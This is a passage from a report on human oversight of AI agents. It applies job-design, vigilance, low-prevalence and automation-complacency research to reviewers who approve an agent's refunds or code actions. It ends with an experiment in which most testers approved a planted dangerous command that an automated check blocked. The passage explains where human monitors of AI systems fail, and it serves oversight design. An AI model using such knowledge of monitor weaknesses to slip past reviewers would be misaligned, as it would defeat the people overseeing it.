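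Toni Wäfler, one of the developers of KOMPASS, has since worked on job design for AI. *Applying Job Design Criteria for Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (Hamouche, Dettling and Wäfler, 2025) criticises systems that leave people only to accept or reject outputs, and describes high, medium and low quality for each of ten job characteristics. For example, a job rates high on task identity if the person has a complete task from planning to follow-up, and low if they perform isolated actions. The refund clerk's job would rate low on both task identity and autonomy.

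Some of the descriptions need changing for oversight. A high rating on feedback requires the AI to give people prompt and clear information about their performance. An agent that misjudges a refund could tell the clerk that approving it was right, so a reviewer's feedback should come from later outcomes or seeded errors. A high rating on problem solving requires the AI not to offer solutions, so a job reviewing an agent's plans could not get one. Hamouche and colleagues have not yet tested their descriptions on real jobs.

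Dettling, Hamouche and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Black Box Problems by Assigning an Active Role to Humans*, go further and propose changing the AI to suit the job. They would replace one large autonomous system with many small agents, each simple enough for a person to follow, and have the person set goals, priorities and strategy. In a railway control room, an agent could identify the trains affected by a blocked line, but the dispatcher would decide how best to reroute them because that choice involves too many trade-offs for one such agent. This would give the dispatcher most of a complete task, though coordinating the agents might become a burden. Dettling and colleagues have not built or tested the arrangement.

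### A score for the two jobs

American psychologists reached a similar idea in a different way with the job characteristics model, which Hackman and Oldham (1974) turned into a questionnaire in *The Job Diagnostic Survey*. The model describes a job on five dimensions. Skill variety is the range of activities and abilities the job requires. Task identity, the dimension closest to the idea of a complete task, is the degree to which someone does a whole piece of work from beginning to end. Task significance is the job's effect on other people. Autonomy is the freedom to decide how to do the work, and feedback is clear information from the work itself about how well one is doing it.

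According to the model, the first three make work feel meaningful, autonomy makes people feel responsible for it, and feedback tells them the results. People need all three experiences to be motivated, so the formula for a job's "motivating potential" multiplies them:

score = (variety + identity + significance) / 3 × autonomy × feedback

Each dimension runs from 1 to 7, so the score runs from 1 to 343. The ratings below are illustrative and do not come from a survey of real reviewers.

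| | Approves each refund | Sets limits, reviews the plan, sees the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Skill variety | 2 | 5 |
| Task identity | 2 | 5 |
| Task significance | 5 | 6 |
| Autonomy | 2 | 5 |
| Feedback | 1 | 5 |
| **Score** | **6** | **about 133** |
| Simple sum | 12 | 26 |

The formula gives the second job 22 times the score of the first, while adding up the ratings gives it about twice the score. The choice of method affects what an employer would do first. Increasing only the clerk's feedback rating from 1 to 5 raises her formula score from 6 to 30, but her sum only from 12 to 16.

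Most of the evidence favours the sum. *The Validity of the Job Characteristics Model* (Fried and Ferris, 1987) reviewed nearly 200 studies and found that a simple sum predicted work outcomes better than the multiplied score. *A review of research on the Job Characteristics Model* (Boonzaier, Ficker and Rust, 2001) also recommends the sum, citing this result and a later study of 1,193 blue-collar workers. It also reports a study of 94 nursing employees in which the multiplied score was better at detecting whether the model worked differently for different people. Feedback may still be the best thing to give the clerk, but the formula is weak evidence for that.

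A larger problem is that these characteristics predict people's feelings about their work much better than their performance. Boonzaier and colleagues report cautious estimates from Fried and Ferris, which the true correlation should exceed in about 90% of settings. The estimate was 0.43 for feedback and job satisfaction, and 0.71 for autonomy and satisfaction with personal growth. For job performance, the estimates for the five characteristics ranged from 0 to 0.13. The second reviewer would very likely enjoy her work more than the clerk does, but the model gives little reason to expect her to do it much better. Later researchers regrouped such characteristics in the SMART model, which appears in the study of tutors overseeing an AI assistant.

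### Completeness and independence

The case for complete tasks in oversight therefore rests mainly on the information they give a reviewer, and less on motivation. Few studies test this directly. *Complete Tasks*, from Germany's federal institute for occupational safety (BAuA), describes the institute's review of how task completeness relates to health, satisfaction and performance, and notes gaps in the research. These outcomes are all broader than detecting someone else's errors.

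The closest test is *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), an experiment in which people used AI agents as everyday assistants and could take part in planning, execution or both. Taking part in planning helped people repair flawed plans, as the theory would predict. But it could also make good plans worse, and it did not bring people's trust closer in line with the quality of the plan or the result. Taking part in execution also helped, and gave the best accuracy on most tasks when plan quality was held constant, which counts against dropping step-by-step checks. However, the participants were using an assistant for themselves, and the experiment could not show what happens to a reviewer after six months.

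There is also an objection in principle. A reviewer who helps make a plan may become a worse judge of it, because she shares its assumptions and has a stake in its success. If she wrongly told the agent that all Monday's parcels were late, she is unlikely to notice the resulting error in its plan. Baum and Laux raise a similar concern about losing critical distance.

*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) offers indirect support. In this preliminary study, an AI planner could gain people's trust by refining its plan, even though the underlying model was the same and no better at planning. A reviewer who asks for changes and gets a revised plan might be reassured in the same way. Explanations, by contrast, made people more accurate at evaluating plans but hardly affected their trust, so a reviewer can learn more about a plan without becoming less critical.

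In a hypothetical set of 100 faulty refunds, 70 result from the agent departing from a sound plan and 30 from a flawed plan. In this example, a reviewer who helped with the planning catches 90% of the first kind, because she knows what the agent should have done, but only 20% of the second. An outsider catches 60% of each.

| | Departures from the plan (70) | Faults in the plan (30) | Total caught |
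|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer who shared in the planning | 63 | 6 | 69 |
| Outsider | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| Both, if their misses are unrelated | 67 | 20 | about 88 |

At these rates, the involved reviewer catches more faults than the outsider as long as fewer than about 43% of them lie in the plan. The table leaves out that her involvement may also prevent some faulty plans. Employing both reviewers catches the most faults, but the figure of 88 assumes that their misses are independent. The gain will be smaller if the outsider relies on the involved reviewer's notes.

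The trade-off is less severe than it looks, because a person can know a plan without having made it. A colleague can tell a reviewer the goal, the relevant facts and the outcome, which is all she needs to compare the result with the goal. She does lose the motivation that comes from setting her own goals. An experiment could separate the effects of information and motivation by giving all reviewers the same information and the same planted faults, but letting only half of them help write the plan.

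If the shop can afford only one reviewer, she could protect some of her independence by writing down what a correct result would look like before she sees the agent's plan. For Monday's storm, she would look up the delayed warehouse and write "about 60 refunds". She would then easily notice if the agent planned to pay 300 refunds.

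## Laboratory experiments on watching for rare events

An employee who watches a dashboard in case an agent pays a bad refund has much in common with a radar operator in the Second World War. Radar operators missed more submarines and aircraft the longer they were on watch, and the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. He published his first results in 1948. Experiments like his measure how many signals people catch, which research on job strain rarely does.

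### The clock test

Mackworth's observers watched a pointer move round a blank dial, one step each second. Twelve times in 20 minutes, or on 1% of its movements, the pointer jumped two steps, and the observers had to report it. Some people watched for two hours without stopping. Their accuracy dropped by about 10% in the first half hour and then fell more slowly. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals the vigilance decrement.

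In *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) report that Mackworth could reduce or remove the decline with a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

### Lost sensitivity or a higher threshold

Observers can detect fewer signals over time because they become less sensitive to them or because their threshold for reporting one rises. Early experiments gave conflicting results about which happens. In 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found only a higher threshold, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague found a loss of sensitivity. Mackworth's observers became less sensitive whether the signals were easy or hard to detect, so making signals stronger may raise detection without preventing the decline.

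In the late 1970s Raja Parasuraman proposed that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and people must compare each one with a standard held in memory. He tested this with sounds played 15 or 30 times a minute. Some people listened for a tone inside a burst of noise, and others for a tone slightly louder than usual, which they could recognise only by remembering the usual one. Sensitivity fell only for the louder tone at the faster rate. In all four conditions, people became less willing to report a signal.

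A 1995 meta-analysis of 138 conditions from 42 studies found that the loss of sensitivity was more widespread. Sensitivity fell in most conditions, by an average of 0.71 in standardised units. The table gives the average loss from the start to the end of a session, with the number of conditions in brackets.

| What people compared | Slow events | Fast events |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, loudness etc., standard present | 0.91 (7) | 0.74 (30) |
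| Brightness, loudness etc., standard in memory | 0.38 (15) | 0.72 (45) |
| Letters, digits etc., standard present | 0.00 (1) | 0.47 (30) |
| Letters, digits etc., standard in memory | 0.78 (3) | 0.76 (5) |

Faster events are associated with a larger decrement in two rows but not in the others, and some cells contain very few conditions. Memory load also has no consistent effect. The safest reading is that faster events and memory load can each make the decrement worse, depending on the task.

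Some of the measured loss of sensitivity may not be real, because observers in these experiments make so few false alarms. Suppose a reviewer sees 200 sound items in each half of a session. In the first half she catches 80% of the faults and wrongly rejects one sound item (0.5%), so her sensitivity, d′, is 0.84 + 2.58 = 3.42. In the second half her threshold for rejecting an item rises by half a standard deviation, but her sensitivity stays the same. She now catches 63% of the faults, and her true false-alarm rate is 0.1%, so she will probably reject no sound items at all. The formula for d′ cannot handle a rate of zero, so a common correction substitutes half an error (0.25%). Her measured d′ then falls to 0.34 + 2.81 = 3.15, even though her true sensitivity has not changed.

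David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek argued that this explains much of the evidence from recent short, easy tasks. They asked people to spot the names of four-legged animals in a stream of words, which for one group included the names of other animals as tempting wrong answers. Sensitivity seemed to fall when they analysed all the words, but not when they compared the targets only with the other animal names. Klein and Feltmate accept that some reported losses are artefacts, but think dismissing all of them is unwarranted. Studies find a higher threshold more consistently than a loss of sensitivity.

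### Three explanations

One explanation of the decrement, called underload, is that monotonous work does too little to hold attention, so the mind drifts. Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued in 2008 that watching is instead hard work that drains a limited supply of attention. Thomson, Besner and Smilek proposed in 2015 that the supply stays the same but people gradually lose control over it, so more of it goes to their own thoughts. These accounts suggest different ways to change the job.

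| | More work | A break | A more interesting task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underload | Slows the decline | Helps by interrupting the monotony, even if it is short | Slows the decline |
| Exhausted attention | Speeds up the decline | Helps if it is long enough to rest | Helps little if the task is just as demanding |
| Failing control | Speeds up the decline if the task leaves no attention to spare | Helps by renewing control | Slows the decline, because people want to stay on the task |

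Evidence is mixed on whether people miss signals because they have too little to do, the "underload" explanation. In 1959 Paul Bakan found that people on watch missed fewer signals when they had an extra task that kept them attentive, which supports it. But detection declines more when events are frequent, which is evidence against it, as is an airport field trial described below.

Evidence on whether breaks restore attention is also mixed. In one experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. Neither the interruption nor Mackworth's telephone call gives people much rest, so both results fit underload or failing control better than exhaustion as an explanation. However, *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* tested people for 40 minutes with a break before the last ten, and their sensitivity after the break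 was still lower than at the start.

Interest and motivation probably matter too. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites an argument that people raise their threshold partly because they become less willing to make an effort. Mackworth tried urging people on without success, which suggests that an employer cannot restore that willingness just by asking.

Klein and Feltmate conclude that no single cause explains all the results and that several often operate together. People usually report more distress and a heavier workload after a vigilance task, according to Buser (2023) in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*. Watching is therefore not restful, which favours the job demands-resources account of the dashboard job over Karasek's.

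### When faults are rare

A person at the clock can miss a signal by looking away for a second. A reviewer, like an airport screener or radiologist, usually has an item in front of them until they decide. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out this difference. People still miss more targets in such tasks when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

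People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with simulated baggage images. When they cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. In later experiments, lowering prevalence alone has typically raised miss rates from about 10% to 30–40%, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026).

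Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Making targets rare raised people's threshold for reporting one by an average of 1.80 standard deviations, but had no reliable effect on their sensitivity (their ability to tell targets from non-targets). This average is probably too high, because small studies tended to find larger shifts. The shift was not reliably smaller for professional searchers than for novices.

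A higher threshold is not necessarily carelessness. Someone who wants to minimise the total cost of mistakes should reject an item when the evidence favours "faulty" over "sound" by more than

(1 − prevalence) / prevalence × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If both mistakes are equally serious, this ratio is 1 when half the items are faulty and 49 when 2% are. A reviewer with a d′ of 2.8, the same as the careful reviewer in the earlier example, might see 1,000 items, 20 of them faulty.

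| | Threshold suited to 50% prevalence | Threshold suited to 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Faults caught, of 20 | 18 | 10 |
| Sound items rejected, of 980 | 79 | 3 |
| Total mistakes | 81 | 13 |

The reviewer makes far fewer mistakes by raising the threshold, but misses half the faults. That would be a bad trade-off if each miss let an agent delete a customer's records. If a miss is 49 times as harmful as a false alarm, the lower threshold is the right one even when only 2% of cases have faults. But a reviewer is unlikely to choose it if colleagues complain about every false alarm and nobody hears about the misses.

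### Remedies in the laboratory

The prevalence effect has proved hard to remove. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several attempts that failed. Forcing people to wait before they answered did not eliminate the effect, which suggests that disabling an "approve" button for a few seconds may not fix sign-off. Showing searchers which parts of the display they had not looked at didn't help either. Filming them improved detection overall but left the effect of prevalence unchanged. Experiments with two searchers have had mixed results.

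Feedback can help or harm, depending on its form. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, people completed ten blocks of 90 trials in 18 minutes. Between the first block and the last, sensitivity fell by 1.09 standard deviations among those without feedback and by 0.40 among those who received it periodically. The feedback group also maintained its hit rate.

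When targets are rare, feedback after every item makes the prevalence effect larger. Caruso and colleagues estimate that it adds about 0.97 standard deviations to the shift in threshold. Almost all of the feedback is about items without a target, so people learn that targets hardly ever appear. Summaries at the end of a block did not enlarge the shift, though all the evidence on them came from one publication. In another experiment, people given summaries that exaggerated their misses became too ready to report cancer in mammograms. Employers could replace the green tick after each approval with an accurate weekly account of the faults reviewers missed.

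The most promising remedy is to add more faults. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to find a letter T among Ls. In one block, 10% of 250 ordinary trials contained a T. In another, the researchers added 50 trials with feedback. For half of the students, the added trials came together, and half of them contained a T. For the rest, the added trials were scattered through the block, and all of them contained a T. Both versions improved detection on the ordinary trials without a significant rise in false alarms. In a later experiment with a harder display, adding scattered trials raised the hit rate from 68% to 76%.

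When people searched for both Ts and Os but the researchers seeded the extra trials with only one of these letters, detection of the other did not improve. Eye tracking showed that people looked earlier at shapes resembling the letter seeded most often. An employer who seeds only duplicate refunds should therefore not expect the clerk to catch more refunds sent to the wrong customer.

The scattered trials also added many Ts, which appeared in 25% of all trials in the first experiment, up from 10%. Other results are less favourable. Catch trials gave no better sensitivity than double screening in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, according to its title. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that bursts of frequent targets in Wolfe's experiments raised false alarms as well as detection.

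### Airport screening

Airports use both seeded errors and limits on watching time. Threat image projection adds stored pictures of guns, knives and bombs to about 1–4% of the X-ray images of passengers' bags. When a screener reports one, the system immediately reveals that the threat was fictional. Under European rules, screeners should normally view images for no more than 20 minutes at a time and then do something else for at least ten (CASRA, *Science Security*, 2018). According to Buser, the limit probably comes from laboratory work on vigilance, not from studies of baggage screening.

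*Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser and two colleagues, 2020) tested the 20-minute limit on screening without a break. In the study, 71 professional screeners each completed two hour-long sessions of simulated bag screening, one with threats in 12.5% of bags and one with threats in 50%. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes, and the other worked straight through. Neither group became worse at detecting threats. The breaks reduced distress but not errors.

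The researchers told the screeners how common threats would be, but the screeners' thresholds still shifted during the session and stabilized only after the first 20 minutes. Seeing how often threats appear seems to influence screeners more than being told. Even 12.5% is far higher than the share of bags with real weapons at a checkpoint, so the experiment could not show how long people can search when threats are that rare.

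In a later airport trial, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023, *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*) randomly assigned screeners in a remote viewing room to keep the 20-minute limit or to work for up to an hour and stop when they felt tired. Over 18 weeks, sessions averaged 21 minutes with the limit and 35 minutes without it. Screeners with the limit detected 85.7% of projected threats, and those without it detected 85.5%. Those who could choose when to stop reported more engagement and no more distress, though knowing they were in a study might also have raised their engagement.

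Within the longer sessions, detection fell over time only when screeners handled many images per minute. If underload were the cause, it should have fallen when they handled few. Exhaustion explains the fall, but not why screeners also became faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search. Buser and colleagues favor the theory that people save effort by deciding sooner and answering "nothing there" more often. If they are right, a long queue of approvals is more dangerous than a long session at a comfortable pace.

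The trial also gives a reason not to set one time limit for everyone. Differences between screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in detection as time, workload and the other measured conditions combined. On average, screeners considered sessions of about 30 minutes best and found it hard to continue after 39 minutes. In a separate laboratory study that Buser and colleagues describe, novices who screened for an hour detected threats equally well whether they had long breaks, short breaks or breaks whenever they liked. Letting workers choose their own pace therefore seems to benefit them without visibly reducing detection, but there is little sign that it improves detection.

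Hit rates on projected threats are a useful but optimistic measure of screeners' performance. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million projections seen by 728 screeners. Screeners who caught more projected threats also did better when testers tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint, but hit rates were lower in those tests. One reason may be that some projections look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, 51 screeners assessed 600 images from their own airport and found about a third unrealistic. A seeded refund with an obviously invented customer name would have the same weakness. Each screener also needs to see many projections, roughly 100 at this airport, before their score is reliable enough for even a first indication.

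### Is the decrement a laboratory artefact?

Many vigilance experiments give students a dull task in which a miss has no consequences. Performance might not decline at all among professionals who care about the outcome, and the best evidence for this comes from breast screening. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, studied how 360 experts in England read mammograms from more than a million women. The experts set their own pace and chose when to rest.

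Their cancer detection rate did not change over 200 consecutive cases, which would take about two hours at the median speed. Their average time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds, and they recalled fewer women for further tests (4.7% at the start and 3.2% by the 200th case). Most of the recalls they avoided would have been false alarms.

This apparent improvement may be another rise in the threshold for recall. English readers recall many women on faint evidence, so they can be stricter without missing many more cancers. The same shift may have led to more missed cancers in a Norwegian programme, where cancer detection fell by about 5% over the first 100 cases. However, that study could not rule out differences between the cases that radiologists read early and late.

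The objection is therefore partly right. Skilled people who control their own pace can work for far longer than 30 minutes without detecting less, and employers should not treat Mackworth's half hour as a biological limit. But the decrement was first seen outside the laboratory, in wartime operators who missed more submarines after searching for about 30 minutes. Training and experience also do not remove the prevalence effect, since it appears in radiologists and airport security officers too.

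### From X-ray images to an agent's work

Reviewing an AI agent's work is more like baggage screening than Mackworth's clock test. The proposed code change or refund stays on the screen, and at an approval gate the reviewer has to respond. Misses are therefore more likely to come from rare faults and long queues than from a momentary lapse of attention. Someone monitoring a dashboard is more like Mackworth's observers, especially if a warning can disappear before anyone acts on it.

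Reading an agent's work could also be harder than visual search. A screener knows what a gun looks like, but an agent can make kinds of errors that nobody has listed, so seeded errors may train reviewers to find only familiar ones. A reviewer also has to compare the work with a goal or a policy. Showing the policy beside each refund would mean the clerk doesn't have to remember it, but the experiments on memory load don't guarantee that this would keep her alert for longer.

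*The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense* applies vigilance research to analysts who monitor computer networks for attacks, and argues that their performance falls sooner when information reaches them faster. Experiments with permission prompts can show more directly whether people get worse at detecting problems as they approve more requests.

The airport trial lasted 18 weeks, far longer than any of the laboratory sessions, and found no sign of screeners wearing down. However, the screeners moved to other checkpoint duties or took a break after each session, and a person who reviews an agent's output all day may not have that relief.

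## Laboratory experiments on supervising automation and approving AI actions

Someone who supervises an automated system may have to notice a fault and then take over the work, often with little warning. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation leaves people these rare, difficult interventions while taking away the practice that would prepare them. Psychologists have since tested parts of her argument in simulated cockpits, and in newer experiments people approve or check an AI agent's work.

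### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge wrote about industrial plants and aircraft. She argued that designers who think people are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers could not figure out how to automate. The operator also has to watch the automatic system and take control if it fails.

Taking control requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level, but after a long period of only watching, he may make it swing above and below the target as a beginner would. He may also be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from the original fault or from his own clumsy correction. Something has usually gone wrong when he takes over, so he needs to be more skilled and less busy than average.

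Knowledge fades in a similar way, because people remember best what they use often. They also learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge warned that the first people to supervise automated plants relied on skills from years of manual work, which later generations would not have. If the same is true of software, developers who learned to program without agents may review code well for years, but their success would not show that the job suits people who never had that practice.

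Bainbridge, and later Grote and colleagues, warned that people monitoring a machine that outperforms them may be unable to check it. Bainbridge thought the operator could then judge only whether the computer's decisions look broadly acceptable. She called the resulting job "very boring but very responsible" and noted that it gives people no chance to build or keep the abilities it requires. At one plant she knew of, night-shift operators switched the process to manual unless managers were present.

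She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if they couldn't. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a system that compensates for a growing fault can hide the fault until nobody can control it. But she opposed making the computer fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. This is a reasonable warning about seeded errors, but an employer can reduce the problem by telling reviewers afterwards which errors were planted, as airports do.

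### Complacency when reliability never changes

Bainbridge expected operators to stop monitoring a system properly once it had worked well for a long time. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested this with 40 people in four half-hour sessions on a flight simulator. In the main task, people steered and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored the gauges and corrected malfunctions. They had to catch any malfunction the software missed. The software's reliability stayed constant for some people and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the people whose software had constant reliability were catching far fewer of the missed malfunctions than the other group.

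*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in more detail an experiment with this design, involving 24 people. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions, of which the software missed two when its reliability was high and seven when it was low. After the fourth block, people whose software varied in reliability caught more than 80% of the misses, while detection remained low among people whose software had constant reliability. When the software stopped correcting malfunctions for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but did not catch up with the other group.

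Prevalence does not easily explain this result. Over 20 minutes, the varying software missed nine malfunctions and the constantly unreliable software missed 14, yet people did better with the varying software. Within the constant group, detection did not differ significantly between people with reliable and unreliable software, although a study this small could have missed a modest difference. Parasuraman and colleagues think that people form a fixed view of a system when they first use it and that every similar experience reinforces this view, whereas changing reliability prevents it from settling.

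When monitoring the gauges was the only task, however, people caught the software's misses very efficiently, whether or not its reliability changed. Complacency in these experiments therefore reflects how people divide their attention between monitoring and other work. This applies well to a developer who writes one piece of code while an agent works on another and sends permission prompts. It applies less well to someone who only watches a dashboard, for whom the vigilance decrement is the greater concern.

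The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice cannot overcome it. The review also found that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, in which people follow a faulty decision aid or fail to act because the aid gave no warning.

An employer should not make an agent less reliable to copy the condition in which reliability varied. It could instead rotate reviewers between agents or kinds of work with different fault rates, or change how many errors it seeds from week to week, but these experiments tested neither. Even the "reliable" software in the simulator missed one malfunction in eight. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency would also be a problem at 99% reliability or above, which is closer to what many reviewers face, but did not test this.

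### Losing track of the situation

Bainbridge also argued that operators who do not control a process lack an up-to-date picture of it. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who must take over suddenly from a machine does not have that time.

Psychologists call this picture situation awareness, and say that people who have lost it are "out of the loop". In 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the idea by having people do a navigation task with help from an expert system, an early kind of AI that recommends decisions. When the expert system failed, people with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. The amount of awareness people lost depended strongly on how much control they had kept while the system was working. Endsley and Kiris concluded that people most likely lost awareness because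 they shifted from active to passive processing, and so understood less when they took in the system's decisions than when they worked on the problem themselves.

Later research mostly supports this. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) cites a 2014 study showing that more automation improves routine performance and reduces workload, but makes people less aware of the situation and worse at recovering from failures. In the online shop, full automation would therefore look like the best design after a trial week in which the refund agent worked normally. The drawbacks would appear only if the agent stopped during a sale and the clerk had to decide which half-finished refunds to pay.

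The navigation experiment measured how people respond once they know that automation has failed. A refund reviewer usually has to find out first that something is wrong, so the result applies more directly to emergency take-overs than to approval queues. But both jobs depend on the reviewer knowing the facts of the case, which an agent often gathers for her.

### Ten minutes of manual work

Bainbridge's proposal for a short period of manual control has some experimental support. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) again used a flight simulation, with three half-hour sessions. People steered and managed the fuel while software monitored the engines. In one group, everyone monitored the engines by hand for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, only people who had missed too many of the software's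 failures did so. In the comparison groups, the software monitored the engines throughout.

All the groups detected few failures in the first 40 minutes. The two groups that did ten minutes of manual work caught significantly more failures afterward than before, even though the software was doing the monitoring again.

The experiment tracked this benefit for only the 40 minutes that remained. It also doesn't show why the manual work helped. People may have regained some skill or had a useful break from routine. They may also have noticed how often engines malfunction, since someone working by hand deals with every malfunction, not only the few that software misses. If so, manual work would help in a similar way to the bursts of frequent targets that help people search for rare ones. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could give another group ten minutes of an unrelated task and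 a third group a film of the malfunctions.

The refund clerk could likewise handle some complaints from start to finish every day without the agent. The shop could require this of everyone or only of clerks whose detection rate had fallen. The second option would take less working time, but it requires enough seeded errors to measure each clerk's detection rate, and clerks might see it as a punishment. In her meta-analysis of 35 studies of automation that changes how much it does, Johnson found that switching control in response to a person's performance gave the smallest and least consistent gains. On average, changing the level of automation improved the handling of failures and related measures by about 0.3 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.55.

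None of the 35 studies measured skill over the long term, so they provide very little evidence about whether people keep their skills. In two, people did the task manually after using automation. One found no difference between adaptive and fixed automation, and the other found a slight decline after adaptive automation. In another experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues automated one of three tasks for 18 people, ten minutes at a time, with manual work before and after. Six others worked without automation for comparison. The experiment found no evidence of a lasting loss of performance when people returned to manual control. That is reassuring about brief automation, but Bainbridge was concerned with people who had not controlled a process for months.

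### Checking after someone else

At an approval gate, the reviewer usually sees work that an agent has already done and sometimes checked. People can put less effort into a task when they share it, which psychologists call social loafing. Cymek and colleagues (2023) tested whether this also happens when the partner is a robot in *Lean back or lean in?*.

Researchers asked 42 students to look for defects in 320 blurred pictures of circuit boards. Students had to move a small window over each picture to see it clearly, which let the researchers record how much of each board they had examined. The students watched a robot arm appear to photograph boards, but the researchers had prepared its results. One group worked alone, while the other received pictures with defects marked in red, apparently by the robot, and had to correct its mistakes. The marks were perfect for the first 240 pictures but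 missed five of the 24 defects in the last 80.

People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, while people working after the robot found 3.3. Both groups uncovered nearly all of every board, took their time and said they had tried hard. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the second group kept moving the window but paid less attention to what it revealed. An employer who logged only how long reviewers spent on each item, or whether they scrolled to the end, would have missed the difference.

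Checking after the robot was still worthwhile. The table shows what would happen to the 24 defects in the last set of pictures if people working alone found 84% of all defects, the same share they found of these five.

| Who checks | Defects found, of 24 |
|---|---|
| Robot alone | 19 |
| Person alone | about 20.2 |
| Robot, then a person as attentive as in the experiment | 22.3 |
| Robot, then a person as attentive as someone working alone | 23.2 |

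People doing the second check therefore found about four-fifths of the defects they would have found if they had stayed as attentive as they were when working alone.

Social loafing is one possible explanation. By the time the robot made its first mistake, people working after it had seen 240 pictures in which it had marked every defect, while people working alone had seen 72 defects they had to find themselves. The prevalence effect would produce the same result. The red marks may also have drawn people's eyes to the wrong places, which an experiment could test by hiding the marks until the person had finished looking.

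Research on people working together makes loafing plausible. In a 2022 experiment that Cymek and colleagues describe, people checked the quality of chemical products after a colleague who made almost no mistakes. They checked less as time went on and missed more defects than people who worked alone. An earlier experiment gives less support for loafing. People who filled gift bags alongside a robot tended to report less effort, but they filled as many bags as they did alone and made no more mistakes.

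Loafing is strongest when nobody can identify or evaluate an individual's contribution, when the partner performs well and when one person's work duplicates another's. All three conditions apply to a clerk who approves a good agent's refunds if the shop never looks at her approvals. The shop could make her contribution visible by recording who approved each refund and re-examining a sample. The sample should include approvals as well as rejections. The circuit-board experiment did not vary accountability, so it cannot show how much this would help.

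The participants were also students, and they knew researchers were observing them, which probably reduced loafing. Cymek told Robohub, a robotics news site, that the next step was to study skilled workers who routinely work with robots.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Another way to keep a reviewer thinking is to make her reach her own judgment before she sees the AI's. This is one of several "cognitive forcing functions", which push people to think more carefully about a problem before or while they receive AI help. Zana Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021 that such measures can reduce overreliance on AI advice. In 2025 Sander de Jong and colleagues reported that partial explanations, which leave the person to complete the reasoning, also reduced it. Dissanayake and colleagues cite both studies, but point out that such research mainly measures outcomes, such as whether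 people follow incorrect advice, and reveals less about how oversight changes during repeated work with an agent.

A reviewer who decides first does the work that the AI was supposed to save. Bainbridge described a 1980 study in which computer assistance made performance worse because the operator made the decisions anyway and then also had to check the computer. If each refund takes two minutes to decide, deciding all 300 of Monday's refunds would take ten hours. The shop could more realistically ask for an independent decision on a random sample or on the largest payments.

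For code, the equivalent of writing down "about 60 refunds" in advance is writing a test that a correct program must pass. This takes far less time than writing the program. It is an open question whether reviewers would keep writing good tests after reviewing several hundred correct programs.

### The test with 1,053 people

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest of these experiments, on permission prompts in the company's coding agent. Anthropic wanted to compare people with an automated check that reads each proposed action and blocks any it classifies as dangerous.

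A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused six that it allowed.

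| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The check alone stopped 937 commands. Together, the check and the testers' refusals would have stopped 943, raising the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Gaube and colleagues call it synergy when people and AI together perform better than either could alone, and on this measure the testers contributed very little.

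The testers contributed even less than their overall detection rate suggests. If they had been equally likely to notice any of the commands, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 that the automated check allowed, but they refused six. People and the check tended to miss the same commands, so an employer should measure what people catch after the check and not assume that the two miss commands independently.

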